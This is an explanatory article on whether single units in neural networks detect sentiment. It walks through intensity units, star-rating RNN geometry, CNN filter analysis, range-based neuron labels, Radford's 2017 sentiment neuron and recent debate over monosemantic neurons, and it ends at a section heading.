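Without the intensity unit, the sentiment unit at 0.8 gives "very positive" a probability of 0.56. The intensity unit raises this to 0.80, and it does the same for "very negative" when the sentiment unit is at −0.8. So it strongly affects the most confident predictions in both directions, but it isn't a sentiment detector, because it carries no information about whether a review is favourable.

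The simplest way to find an intensity unit is to plot its five centred weights in class order. A sentiment unit gives a slope and an intensity unit gives a U shape. Multiplying the weights by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 respectively, adding the products and dividing by 10 gives the sentiment part. Using the multipliers 1, 0, −2, 0 and 1 and dividing by 6 gives the intensity part. A unit with centred weights of −1, −1, −2, 1 and 3 scores 1 on both measures, so it is an equal mixture of the two. Each unit of activation raises the very positive logit by 5 and the very negative logit by 1, relative to neutral.

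We can also plot the unit's average activation for each star rating. An intensity unit should produce a U shape, with high averages for the lowest and highest ratings. The plot needs signed activations because a two-pole sentiment unit produces the same U shape if we drop the sign.

In a two-class softmax classifier, a last-layer unit can't support both the positive and negative classes at once. If its weights to the two classes are a and b, the centred weights are (a − b)/2 and −(a − b)/2, which are equal and opposite, so raising the odds of one class lowers the odds of the other by the same factor. A unit with equal weights to both classes would respond to intensity but leave the prediction unchanged. With three classes, centred weights of 1, −2 and 1 are possible, so a unit can support two classes against the third.

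Unlike a last-layer unit, a unit in an earlier layer can raise the log-odds of the positive class for some texts and lower them for others. Suppose a classifier computes s, which is 1 for favourable texts and −1 for unfavourable ones, and an earlier unit has activation h. Two ReLU units in the last layer compute ReLU(h + s − 1) and ReLU(h − s − 1), and the log-odds are the first minus the second. For a favourable text, raising h from 0 to 1 raises the log-odds from 0 to 1. For an unfavourable text, the same change lowers them from 0 to −1. The earlier unit therefore amplifies whichever sentiment s indicates, and the gradient of the log-odds with respect to h changes sign between the two texts.

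### What star-rating networks keep track of

*The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence on whether trained classifiers separate intensity from sentiment. It studied recurrent networks trained to predict star ratings on Yelp and Amazon. There were three types of network, including LSTMs and GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM. The GRUs had 256 hidden units, so the network's state after each word is a point in 256-dimensional space.

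In a network trained on one-to-five-star Yelp reviews, two directions accounted for more than 98% of the variation in the hidden states, so the states stayed close to a plane. Their position in this plane almost entirely determined the predicted rating.

The researchers then examined how long a small change in the state lasts if no further words arrive. Most changes faded in the time it takes to process a few words. Two kinds lasted for about the length of a review, and both lay almost entirely within the plane. Aitken and colleagues call these integration modes because they let the network add up evidence across words. Networks trained on only two classes have one integration mode, and their states stay near a line.

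The researchers looked at how individual words move the state to find out what the two dimensions track. "Horrible" had a different effect from several uses of a weaker word like "poor", a difference that a single running total of sentiment could not produce. "Okay" counted as evidence for a middling rating. The two dimensions seemed to correspond roughly to sentiment (good or bad) and intensity (strong or neutral).

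Aitken and colleagues tested this reading with an artificial language in which each word has a score for both:

| Word | Sentiment | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| awesome | 2 | 1 |
| good | 1 | −0.5 |
| okay | 0 | −2 |
| bad | −1 | −0.5 |
| awful | −2 | 1 |

The total sentiment and total intensity determine the rating. One "awesome" gives a sentiment of 2 and an intensity of 1, which means five stars. Two uses of "good" also give a sentiment of 2, but an intensity of −1, which means four stars. If the intensity is negative and larger in size than the sentiment, as with "okay", the rating is three stars. Networks trained on this language closely resembled those trained on real reviews. In both, the states lay near a plane, and each rating had its own direction, arranged in order from one star to five. Networks trained on a simpler language with only sentiment scores were a worse match. These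 results support the interpretation, but the researchers designed the artificial language around these two dimensions, and other pairs of scores might have matched too.

Five classes could require four dimensions, since softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Networks trained on unordered categories used one dimension fewer than the number of classes. Star ratings need fewer because neighbouring ratings share vocabulary. For example, a word that is common in five-star reviews tends to be common in four-star reviews too. In a table of how often each word occurs with each rating, two dimensions explained more than 95% of the variation.

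A network can sort reviews into five classes using a single sentiment score, but less accurately than with two dimensions. When the researchers increased the penalty on large weights, the plane eventually collapsed into a line and accuracy dropped sharply. These networks tracked one sentiment score and divided the line into five sections, one per rating.

Aitken and colleagues also trained a network to decide separately whether a comment expressed admiration and whether it expressed approval. The network's hidden states occupied a plane even though there were only two labels, because the network makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label and the total amount of evidence matters. A last-layer unit with the same weight to both labels can therefore raise both probabilities. The two-class restriction applies only when the classes are mutually exclusive.

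None of this means that a star-rating network contains an intensity unit. The second dimension is a direction, which can involve all 256 units. If the states lie near a plane, each unit's activation is approximately

activation = constant + a × sentiment + b × intensity

where a and b differ from unit to unit. A pure intensity unit would need a to be close to zero, and nothing in the paper suggests that training favours this. Suppose instead that a and b are both 0.3 and the constant is zero. With sentiment and intensity scored from −1 to 1, a rave (1, 1) gives an activation of 0.6, a savage review (−1, 1) gives 0 and a bland one (0, −1) gives −0.3. Someone who read only the most active reviews would probably label this unit "strong praise" and miss that it is also more active on the savage review than on the bland one.

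Recent work on large language models has found a similar second dimension. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (pleasant or unpleasant) and arousal (calm or excited). Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, measured how easily a simple classifier could use a model's activations to distinguish pairs of emotions, then mapped the emotions so that easily distinguished ones lay far apart. The map had a V shape, with neutral at the point and positive and negative emotions along the two arms. It matched human ratings of valence and arousal significantly better than chance in 36 of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B and in 17 of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

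A V shape could mislead someone looking for a sentiment unit, because arousal increases along both arms. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) warns that a direction fitted only to positive and negative labels mixes valence with arousal. The two can be partly separated, though. Sun, Yan and colleagues (*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, 2026) added an arousal direction to the activations of Llama 3.1-8B while it generated text. At the strongest setting, arousal in the text rose by 0.50 on a five-point scale with almost no change in valence. Adding the valence direction, however, raised arousal both when it made the text more pleasant (by 0.49) and when it made the text more unpleasant (by 0.22).

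Sun and colleagues also found that arousal was harder to locate than valence. The main axis of variation among the emotions recovered valence with a correlation of 0.89, while no single axis did better than 0.54 for arousal. Combining several axes raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. These axes are themselves combinations of units, so the result doesn't rule out an individual arousal unit, but it gives no reason to expect one. Arousal also differs somewhat from strength of opinion, since a reviewer can calmly call a film the best ever made.

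### Different triggers in one unit

A unit may respond to phrases that have little in common. Its effect in the last layer depends only on its activation, so two phrases that produce the same activation change the log-odds by the same amount. Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 on both "superb" and "refund", and its weight for the positive class is 1 higher than its weight for the negative class. Either word then adds 3 to the log-odds of positive through this unit. A negative review containing "refund" will be classified correctly only if the rest of the classifier contributes less than −3.

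Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, found filters with more than one kind of trigger. They trained small networks to label reviews of films, electronics and local businesses as positive or negative. The filters work like those that Dhamdhere and colleagues studied, except that each covers two to four words and has outgoing weights straight to the classes. Since a filter's score for a phrase is the sum of a score for each word in its position, one can see which words produced it. These are four phrases that activated one filter in the network for Yelp business reviews:

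| Phrase | First word | Second word | Third word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 |
| also well worth | 1.83 | 3.06 | 4.22 | 9.11 |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 | 7.69 |

The first two phrases get most of their score from the last word, and the other two get most of theirs from "go wrong". When the researchers grouped the filter's phrases by these patterns, 83% fell into the group with intensified praise and 17% into the group with "go wrong". The second group fits a filter for praise because on Yelp "go wrong" usually follows "can't" or "won't", as in "you can't go wrong".

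So both triggers are usually signs of praise, and the filter is more consistent than its list of phrases suggests. It is still not a reliable detector of praise, because it covers only three words and gives "go wrong when" the same score whether the word before it is "can't" or "things". A complaint that "things go wrong when it's busy" would push the prediction towards positive. This mistake is rare here but could be common in a different dataset.

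Examining only the top few phrases can miss triggers like these. Jacovi and colleagues therefore collected all phrases that scored above a threshold and grouped them by their word-by-word pattern. For each high-scoring phrase, they also looked for low-scoring phrases that differ by one word. A filter in the electronics network scored "is surprisingly good" at 9.42 and "is not good" at only 1.70, because "not" in the middle position scored −3.4. Another filter might score those two phrases equally, and the top phrases alone would not show this difference between the filters.

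Different levels of activation can also go with different sentiments. Consider a three-class classifier with a single non-negative unit, which is low on neutral texts, moderate on complaints and high on praise. The outgoing weights are 0 for neutral, 2 for negative and 4 for positive, and the biases are 0, −1 and −4:

| Activation | Neutral score | Negative score | Positive score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
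| 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 | Neutral |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Negative |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | Positive |

The unit supports the negative class at an activation of 1 and the positive class at 2, even though all activations are non-negative and the weights stay the same. Each class score is a linear function of the activation, so each class can have the highest score over at most one continuous range of activations. With two classes, the prediction can switch only once as the activation rises. Finding such a unit requires reading texts with low, middle and high activations.

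### Contributions that other units outweigh

The last explanation is that the rest of the classifier can outweigh a unit that is working normally. Suppose a unit adds 1.5 to the log-odds of positive and the rest of the classifier adds −4. The total is −2.5, so the probability of positive is 0.08 and the classifier predicts negative. The unit still raised that probability, which would have been 0.02 without it. But in a list of the reviews that activate the unit most and their final predictions, the unit would appear to support a negative prediction.

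Jacovi and colleagues give an example from a network with only ten filters that classifies electronics reviews. One filter has a larger outgoing weight to the positive class than to the negative class. In a review the network labelled positive, this filter's highest score was 4.12, for a phrase ending in "fits perfectly". In a review the network labelled negative, its highest score was 3.59, for "work overall a", which spans the end of "didn't work" and the start of "overall a bad product". The filter added almost as much to the positive score in the second review as in the first, but other filters responded to "didn't work" and "a bad product".

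This is partly because the networks are designed so that every filter passes on its highest score, even if no phrase in the review matches it well. In the positive review, six of the ten filters favoured the negative class, and two of those six picked phrases containing "fits perfectly". Most of the six scores were low, and if we measured each score relative to its filter's average, some might count as evidence for the positive class, like the ReLU unit with an activation of zero.

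To separate accidental scores from meaningful ones, the researchers used what they call purity, the share of a filter's scores above a threshold that come from texts where the classifier predicted the filter's own class. They set each filter's threshold at the lowest value with a purity of 0.75. On film reviews, accuracy rose slightly when all scores below the thresholds were replaced with zero, even though this discarded about 44% of all scores and 99.99% of one filter's scores.

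At a purity of 0.75, up to a quarter of a unit's high scores still occur on texts where the prediction went the other way. Jacovi and colleagues also note that purity tends to fall as the number of filters grows, because each filter contributes less to the decision. By this measure, a unit in a network with thousands of units could look unreliable even if it responded perfectly to one aspect of sentiment. A better check is to plot, for each review, the unit's contribution to the log-odds against the total from everything else. The prediction goes against the unit when the two have opposite signs and the total from everything else is larger in magnitude.

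In deeper networks it is harder to separate one unit's effect from those of the others. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) describes an experiment on a transformer trained to recognise emotions in Reddit comments. On a comment praising a horror podcast, changing one neuron in layer 10 altered the predicted sentiment, but changing it together with two others did not, because their effects cancelled its own. Such mismatches between single neurons and groups occurred in only 0.96% of cases.

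### Should labels apply to ranges of activation?

If one unit can be involved in different predictions at different activations, perhaps each activation range should have its own label. This extends the idea of labelling each pole separately, which Cammarata expects to work for most neurons. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) propose a method for labelling ranges, called NeuronLens, in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*. They tested it on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, mainly in the second-to-last layer. They use "neuron" to mean one of the numbers in the model's hidden state.

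Haider and colleagues first argue that polysemantic neurons, which they define as neurons salient for more than one class, are common. For each class, they ranked neurons by salience and took the top 30%. In GPT-2, the groups for positive and negative IMDB reviews overlapped by more than 60%, while two random groups of that size would overlap by about 30%.

For sentiment, this conclusion depends heavily on how they define salience, which is the average absolute activation on texts of a class. Three invented neurons show the problem:

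| Neuron | Activation on positive reviews | Activation on negative reviews | Salience for positive | Salience for negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-pole sentiment detector | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Constant neuron | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Praise detector | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The constant neuron and the two-pole detector are the top two for both classes, so the overlap is complete, even though the constant neuron has the same activation on every text and the two-pole detector is an ideal sentiment detector. Only the praise detector's salience differs between the classes, and it ranks last for both. The overlap of over 60% could therefore come from many polysemantic neurons, many two-pole neurons, or many neurons with large activations on every text.

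Ranking neurons by the size of the difference between their class means would remove the constant neuron but not the overlap. With two classes, this size is the same for both, so the two rankings would be identical. Positive and negative are opposite ends of one scale, so a neuron that responds to both isn't polysemantic in the usual sense. The overlap is more informative for datasets like AG News, where the classes are subjects such as sport and business.

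For each class, Haider and colleagues compared the distribution of every neuron's activations with a normal distribution. They counted a neuron as practically normal if the two cumulative distributions never differed by more than 10 percentage points. On IMDB, almost all neurons in GPT-2 and Llama passed. The test is fairly lenient, but it rules out neurons whose activations for one class fall into several widely separated clusters.

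Each class then gets a range on each neuron, from 2.5 standard deviations below the mean to 2.5 above. This covers nearly 99% of a normal distribution. It does not guarantee that other classes stay outside. If two classes have normal distributions with the same standard deviation, the result depends on the gap between their means:

| Gap between the means, in standard deviations | Share of the other class inside the range | Accuracy of a single cut-off halfway between the means |
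|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 69% |
| 2 | 69% | 84% |
| 3 | 31% | 93% |
| 5 | 1% | 99% |

A neuron with a gap of 2 is a respectable sentiment classifier, since one cut-off correctly sorts 84% of the reviews in a balanced set. But 69% of positive reviews would fall in the range labelled "negative", so most activations would carry both labels. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions partly overlap, and the amount of overlap they measured varies a lot by model. For pairs of classes in an emotion dataset, 56% of the overlaps in BERT were below a quarter, compared with 4% in Llama, where 42% were above three quarters.

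Range labels are also unnecessary for two classes with equal spread, because the log-odds of one class against the other are a linear function of the activation. If the means are 0.8 and −0.8 and both standard deviations are 0.8, the log-odds of positive in a balanced dataset are 2.5 times the activation. A single signed weight captures this relationship completely and, unlike a range label, distinguishes an activation of 0.1 from one of 0.8. Ranges could help when the spreads differ or when there are at least three classes, as in the example with neutral texts, complaints and praise.

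Haider and colleagues tested their ranges by trying to erase one class at a time. They compared setting the selected neurons to zero on every text with doing so only when the activation fell in the target class's range. If the ranges correspond to classes, the second method should lower accuracy on the target class about as much as the first, and lower it less on the other classes. This held for subject classification. In GPT-2, zeroing whole neurons lowered accuracy on the target class of AG News by 87 percentage points and on the other classes by 16, while zeroing only within ranges lowered it by 85 and 6. The range method also did less harm to general language ability. In Llama, erasing AG News classes raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 7.0 to 12.8 with whole neurons but only to 8.0 with ranges.

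On sentiment, the two methods gave nearly the same results. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over erasing each of the two classes:

| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neurons | Target class, ranges | Other class, whole neurons | Other class, ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | −19.0 | −18.5 | +5.9 | +5.8 |
| GPT-2, IMDB | −77.8 | −75.8 | +2.8 | +3.5 |
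| Llama, IMDB | −76.0 | −75.7 | −39.4 | −38.4 |
| BERT, SST | −5.1 | −6.0 | +3.1 | +3.1 |
| GPT-2, SST | −16.5 | −15.9 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| Llama, SST | −41.1 | −40.8 | −37.3 | −35.5 |

The largest advantage for ranges is 1.8 points, for Llama on SST. The benefit was clearer in BERT's confidence. The probability it gave to the correct answer on the other class fell by 5 to 9 points when whole neurons were switched off, but rose slightly when only ranges were. Haider and colleagues suggest that models store broad two-way distinctions more redundantly. A simpler possibility is that the ranges for positive and negative reviews overlap so much that both methods switch off nearly the same activations. The gains in BERT and GPT-2 on the other class are also expected, because in a two-class task, losing evidence for one class makes the other more likely.

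These experiments also provide little evidence about individual units. In the main comparison, the researchers changed half of the neurons in BERT and GPT-2, and 30% of those in Llama, all at once. For AG News, they did read texts from different parts of single neurons' activation ranges. One neuron's mid-range examples for science and technology were about microprocessors, while those near the top of the range included telecoms pricing and other business matters. A star-rating classifier would be well suited to trying this with sentiment, because its classes are ordered and a moderate activation might reliably mean "positive" while a high one means "very positive". The sentiment datasets in the paper have only two classes, so they cannot test this.

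## The case that one unit can detect sentiment

Haider and colleagues changed large groups of neurons at once, so their results are little evidence of what a single unit can do. The main evidence on that question is still the 2017 study in which Radford and colleagues found the sentiment unit. They wanted a network whose hidden units would together capture the sentiment of a text without any sentiment labels, and they came across the unit while working out why their network did this so well.

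Earlier researchers had trained a network on books and then tested it on tasks such as judging consumer reviews. Radford and colleagues suspected that novels were poor training text for such tasks, and that existing networks had too little capacity to keep the details that matter. They trained on Amazon reviews instead because these resemble the reviews they wanted to classify.

### A network trained to predict the next byte

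The network was a multiplicative LSTM with a single layer of 4,096 units. Each unit in an LSTM has a memory cell, and the network updates the cell's value at every byte:

new value = forget gate × old value + input gate × candidate

The candidate is the new information, and each cell has its own gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. If a cell's forget gate stays at 0.999 and nothing new comes in, the cell keeps about 90% of its value over 100 bytes, compared with 37% at 0.99. In the multiplicative version, the current byte also changes how the previous state feeds into the update. Radford and colleagues chose this version because it learned faster than an ordinary LSTM in their trials.

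Training was one pass through 38 billion bytes of reviews and took about a month on four graphics processors. After training, the network reached 1.12 bits per byte, equivalent to giving the correct next byte a probability of about 0.46 every time.

A record of sentiment would help with this task because, after three sentences of complaint, a review is more likely to continue with "waste" than with "wonderful". But the task doesn't require the network to keep that record in one cell, and a combination of 500 cells could have stored it just as well.

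### How the penalty exposed the unit

The first clue came from a logistic regression that Radford and colleagues fitted to the final values of the memory cells. They used an L1 penalty because it worked better than the usual ridge penalty with very few labelled examples. OpenAI reports that the classifier used surprisingly few of the 4,096 units. It matched a convolutional network trained on all 6,920 labelled sentences from SST after training on 11 of them, and it matched the previous best system, an ensemble of 30 models, after training on 232.

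The advantage of the L1 penalty is evidence about individual units, and not only about the hidden state as a whole. Suppose the best classifier needs a weight of 4 on a sentiment signal. If one unit carries the signal, the weights are 4, 0, 0 and 0. If the signal is instead a direction that involves four units equally, the weights are 2, 2, 2 and 2. The two sets of weights describe directions of the same length:

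| Where the signal lies | Weights | Ridge penalty (sum of squares) | L1 penalty (sum of sizes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one unit | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Across four units | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 16 | 8 |

A classifier with a ridge penalty does equally well whether the sentiment signal lies in one unit or is spread across many, because the penalty is the same in both cases. An L1 penalty favours signals that line up with single units, and it helps most when nearly all the other units are irrelevant. The better results with L1 therefore suggest that sentiment was concentrated in a few units, but not necessarily in one, since a signal shared by five or ten of the 4,096 units would also favour L1.

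Radford and colleagues then compared the contributions of individual units on several datasets, and one unit stood out.

### What the unit does on film reviews

A histogram of the unit's final activations on IMDB reviews has two clearly separated peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. Some of the separation comes from the dataset, which leaves out reviews with middling ratings. Even so, the network had trained only on product reviews, without sentiment labels.

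The researchers next used the unit as a classifier by itself. They fitted a single cut-off and labelled every review on one side of it positive and every review on the other side negative. The table compares the result with three other methods on IMDB:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier using sequences of up to three words | 91.87% |
| Sentiment unit with one cut-off | 92.30% |
| All 4,096 units | 92.88% |
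| Best system at the time | 94.09% |

Chance can't explain the unit's 92.30% accuracy on IMDB's 25,000 test reviews, even though the researchers selected the unit from 4,096. If none of the units had anything to do with sentiment, the best of them would classify about 51% of the reviews correctly. We would expect 92.30% accuracy if the activations for positive and negative reviews had normal distributions of equal spread with means almost three standard deviations apart.

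Adding the other 4,095 units lets the classifier get only 145 more reviews right. Radford and colleagues concluded that this one unit holds almost all the sentiment information in the model. The comparison supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that the unit is nearly sufficient on its own for a linear classifier. Adding the other units would also bring little improvement if they held much of the same information. Testing for this requires removing the unit and measuring how well the rest perform, as Donnelly and Roegiest later did.

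The unit's value also changes sensibly within a review. Radford and colleagues coloured the text of six reviews according to the unit's value after each character, drawing them at random from 100 in which the value varied a lot. They describe its value as a running estimate of the local sentiment. OpenAI notes large shifts at words like "best" and "horrendous", which a simple word detector would also produce. But in a sentence about something that "got lost in the film", the unit moved towards negative after "lost", then moved further at the end of the sentence. Since "in the film" expresses no opinion, the unit does more than tally opinion words.

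The word "local" matters because the unit's value may not reflect the sentiment of a whole document. Relative to other methods, the network did worse on whole documents than on single sentences, and Radford and colleagues think it gave more weight to the last few sentences of a long review. A favourable review that ends with complaints about the cinema's car park could therefore leave the unit at a negative value, which would be an error on the IMDB task even though it matched the most recent text.

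Results on other datasets suggest that the network learned more about sentiment in reviews than about opinion in general. The classifier using all units reached 86.9% on short extracts from film reviews, compared with a previous best of 83.1%, and 91.4% on customer reviews, compared with 86.3%. But on MPQA, a dataset for judging the polarity of opinions, it reached 88.5%, well below the 93.3% of a supervised network. These figures are for the full set of units, so they don't measure how well the sentiment unit alone does outside reviews.

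Radford and colleagues were confused that their network beat all earlier systems on SST with two classes but fell short of the best one with five, at 52.9% against 53.6%. Part of the explanation may be that the network had learned mainly a single scale from bad to good, which would prepare it better for two classes than for five. Aitken and colleagues later found that networks that predict star ratings normally use a second dimension, roughly intensity, and classify less accurately when they have only one.

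### Reviews written with the unit held fixed

To test whether the language model itself uses the sentiment unit, Radford and colleagues held the unit at a positive or a negative value while the model wrote reviews one byte at a time. Accuracy figures can't show this, because a classifier added afterwards could use a signal that has no effect on the model's own predictions.

The model generated reviews that highly recommended well-fitting trousers and called a hammock the best ever when the unit was held positive, and one that called a blank package a waste of time and money when it was held negative. The products varied between samples while the sentiment mostly followed the unit, which suggests that the unit affects a review's attitude without determining its subject. This is the study's strongest evidence that the unit has a function, because changing the unit changed the text.

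The samples don't all fit that summary neatly. One review from the negative setting begins "Great little item" and then complains that the item is hard to attach to a crib. One from the positive setting is barely coherent and ends up praising a newsletter. The experiment also holds the unit at one value for an entire review, whereas the network normally updates it at every byte. The results show that the unit can steer what the model writes, but not how much the model normally depends on it, since other units could supply the same signal when this one is absent.

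### Reproductions and the sign of the unit

NVIDIA also found a sentiment unit when reproducing the work, as did Donnelly and Roegiest, so the original unit is unlikely to be an accident of one network's random starting weights. The reproduced unit had the opposite polarity, with negative values for praise and positive values for complaint.

The change of sign does not count against the finding. As with the tanh units discussed earlier, negating the weights that produce an LSTM memory cell's candidate value and those that read the cell flips the cell's sign without changing what the network computes. Training is equally likely to produce either version, so about half of all reproductions should have the opposite sign. Code that treats a high value as praise needs to check the sign first.

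### Why sentiment might settle in one unit

The structure of an LSTM may explain the result. The gates act on each memory cell separately, so a single cell is well suited to holding a quantity for hundreds of bytes. The network can keep a running record of sentiment in one cell if that cell's forget gate stays close to 1 and drops towards 0 when the opinion changes. If the record were a combination of 500 cells, all 500 forget gates would have to behave alike, or the combination would drift as some cells forgot faster than others. This makes a single sentiment unit plausible but doesn't prove that training will produce one.

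Arora and colleagues propose a similar idea for transformers. Inside an MLP block, each neuron's activation passes through its own nonlinear function, which gives individual neurons a special status that arbitrary combinations lack. The block then mixes the activations by multiplying them by the output weights. Arora and colleagues tested the activations before this mixing, whereas earlier studies that found neurons inferior to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had tested the block's output.

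Their test looks for a circuit, a small part of the model that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. The behaviour was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, for example "are" instead of "is" after "The parents". The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence, with 300 sentence pairs of each kind for finding the circuit and 40 for checking it. In each pair, one sentence has a singular subject and the other a plural one.

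For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two sentences by the gradient of the score difference between the two verbs. They kept the neurons with the highest results and set all the others to their average activations. Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Each term is the average score difference between the correct and incorrect verbs, and "nothing" means that all the neurons are set to their averages. If the difference is 5 for the full model, 4.6 for the circuit alone and 1 for nothing, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. The researchers also measured completeness, which uses the same formula but sets only the circuit's neurons to their averages, and for which lower is better. If the difference is then 1.2, completeness is (1.2 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.05, so the rest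 of the model can do very little without the circuit.

Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the mixed outputs. RelP, a better way to compute gradients, eliminated the remaining difference from SAE features. It treats the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers for a given sentence, so it needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. In a second task, the model had to work out which state a city is in and then name that state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

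These results remove a general reason to doubt that single neurons are worth studying. However, they are not about sentiment, and a circuit of 200 neurons, though very small for a language model, is still much larger than a single unit.

### How many neurons have one job

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the broadest recent claim for individual neurons, estimating that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function. The audit behind this estimate left 2% to 4% of poles unexplained. Cammarata also examined smaller sets more closely and found that, counting only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

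Much of the argument concerns why unrelated things seemed to share neurons. The standard explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have units by overlapping them. A famous example came from InceptionV1, an image model in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who helped publicise the example in 2020, now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. According to IBTimes UK, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation the other way. It responds to pool tables too, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

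The V-shape explanation also covers images that had nothing to do with the original puzzle, including some that leave the neuron inactive. That makes it better than the kind of similarity a clever observer can find between almost any two things. Labels for units in a text classifier should meet the same standard. Jacovi and colleagues found a filter that responds to both "super intriguing" and "go wrong". "Praise on Yelp" is a reasonable label for that filter if it correctly predicts which new phrases will activate it.

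Cammarata says apparent mixtures usually come from recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends from its first trigger to related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last triggers would call the neuron polysemantic. Other apparent mixtures came from poor tools. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to respond to unrelated things because the software analyzed only the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting the word "boat".

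Better tools have clearly changed the results, but it is hard to tell by how much. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points, so the criterion for "one main meaning" matters much more than sampling. The newsletter thezvi, which is broadly favourable to the essay, warns against comparing the 1.7% and 90% figures directly.

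The technical companion by Tigges and colleagues replaces the question of meaning with one about function. For each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the researchers traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

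| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict from the description whether the neuron will be active in a passage, compared with random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token, to repair the damage from removing it | 73% of the repairable damage |
| Write new text to activate the neuron | Higher activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

A description can pass the first test even if it is too broad. If a neuron responds only to favourable reviews but is described only as responding to "reviews", every passage that activates it fits the description and hardly any random passage does, so the description scores very well without mentioning sentiment. Testing a supposed sentiment neuron would require favourable and unfavourable reviews of the same products. The simulation test is more demanding because it measures the strength of each activation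 and its effect on the model's predictions.

Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron adds to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time. This count excludes a neuron that promotes "great" when its activation is positive and "tedious" when it is negative, because it never adds both at once. It also excludes a neuron that promotes the same word for two unrelated reasons, like the one for "John". The result shows that a neuron's effect on a given occasion is usually coherent, but the neuron may still have several triggers.

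Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. They then used the output weights of selected neurons to steer models, and this worked about as well as steering methods that require training. The technique is similar to holding the sentiment unit fixed while the network writes a review, and its success suggests that the 2017 result was not specific to LSTMs.

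### Objections to the 90% estimate

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting, but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. Nanda objects to the loose definition of a single-meaning neuron and thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata concedes part of this in footnotes. For instance, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump, which could count as one meaning or several depending on the definition.

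Cammarata thinks little depends on the exact count. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes a passage in which Cammarata calls monosemanticity "almost the wrong question" and would rather ask what a neuron lets through and what it blocks. The essay now describes the image neuron more carefully. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that an October 30 revision clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they share.

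Sentiment detection needs a more precise definition than this. A neuron that responds strongly to praise and weakly to any mention of a film's cast may have "one main job, with offshoots" by Cammarata's standard. But a classifier adds up weak contributions as well as strong ones, so the names in a long review could push its score towards positive whatever the reviewer thought of the film.

Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that people may understand part of what a neuron does without ever being sure they understand all of it. A neuron that has a harmless function by itself could do something quite different in combination with another. The intensity unit described earlier is a simple example, since it favours one extreme over the other only in combination with a sentiment unit.

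*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) raises a separate challenge about how few neurons a model needs. It extended the sparsity test of Tigges and colleagues from one model to 23. The test keeps the strongest activations for each token, sets the rest to zero and allows the prediction error to rise by 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that had to be kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token.

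The figure for the model that Tigges and colleagues tested also depends on which neurons are counted and how they are ranked. They kept 7.8% of the neurons in the parts of the model selected for each token and left another part, which is always active, untouched. When inneratom-ai included that part, the share was about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced it to 12%. These results show that readable neurons can be very numerous, even for a single prediction. They don't contradict the estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

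### Whether sentiment has its own neuron

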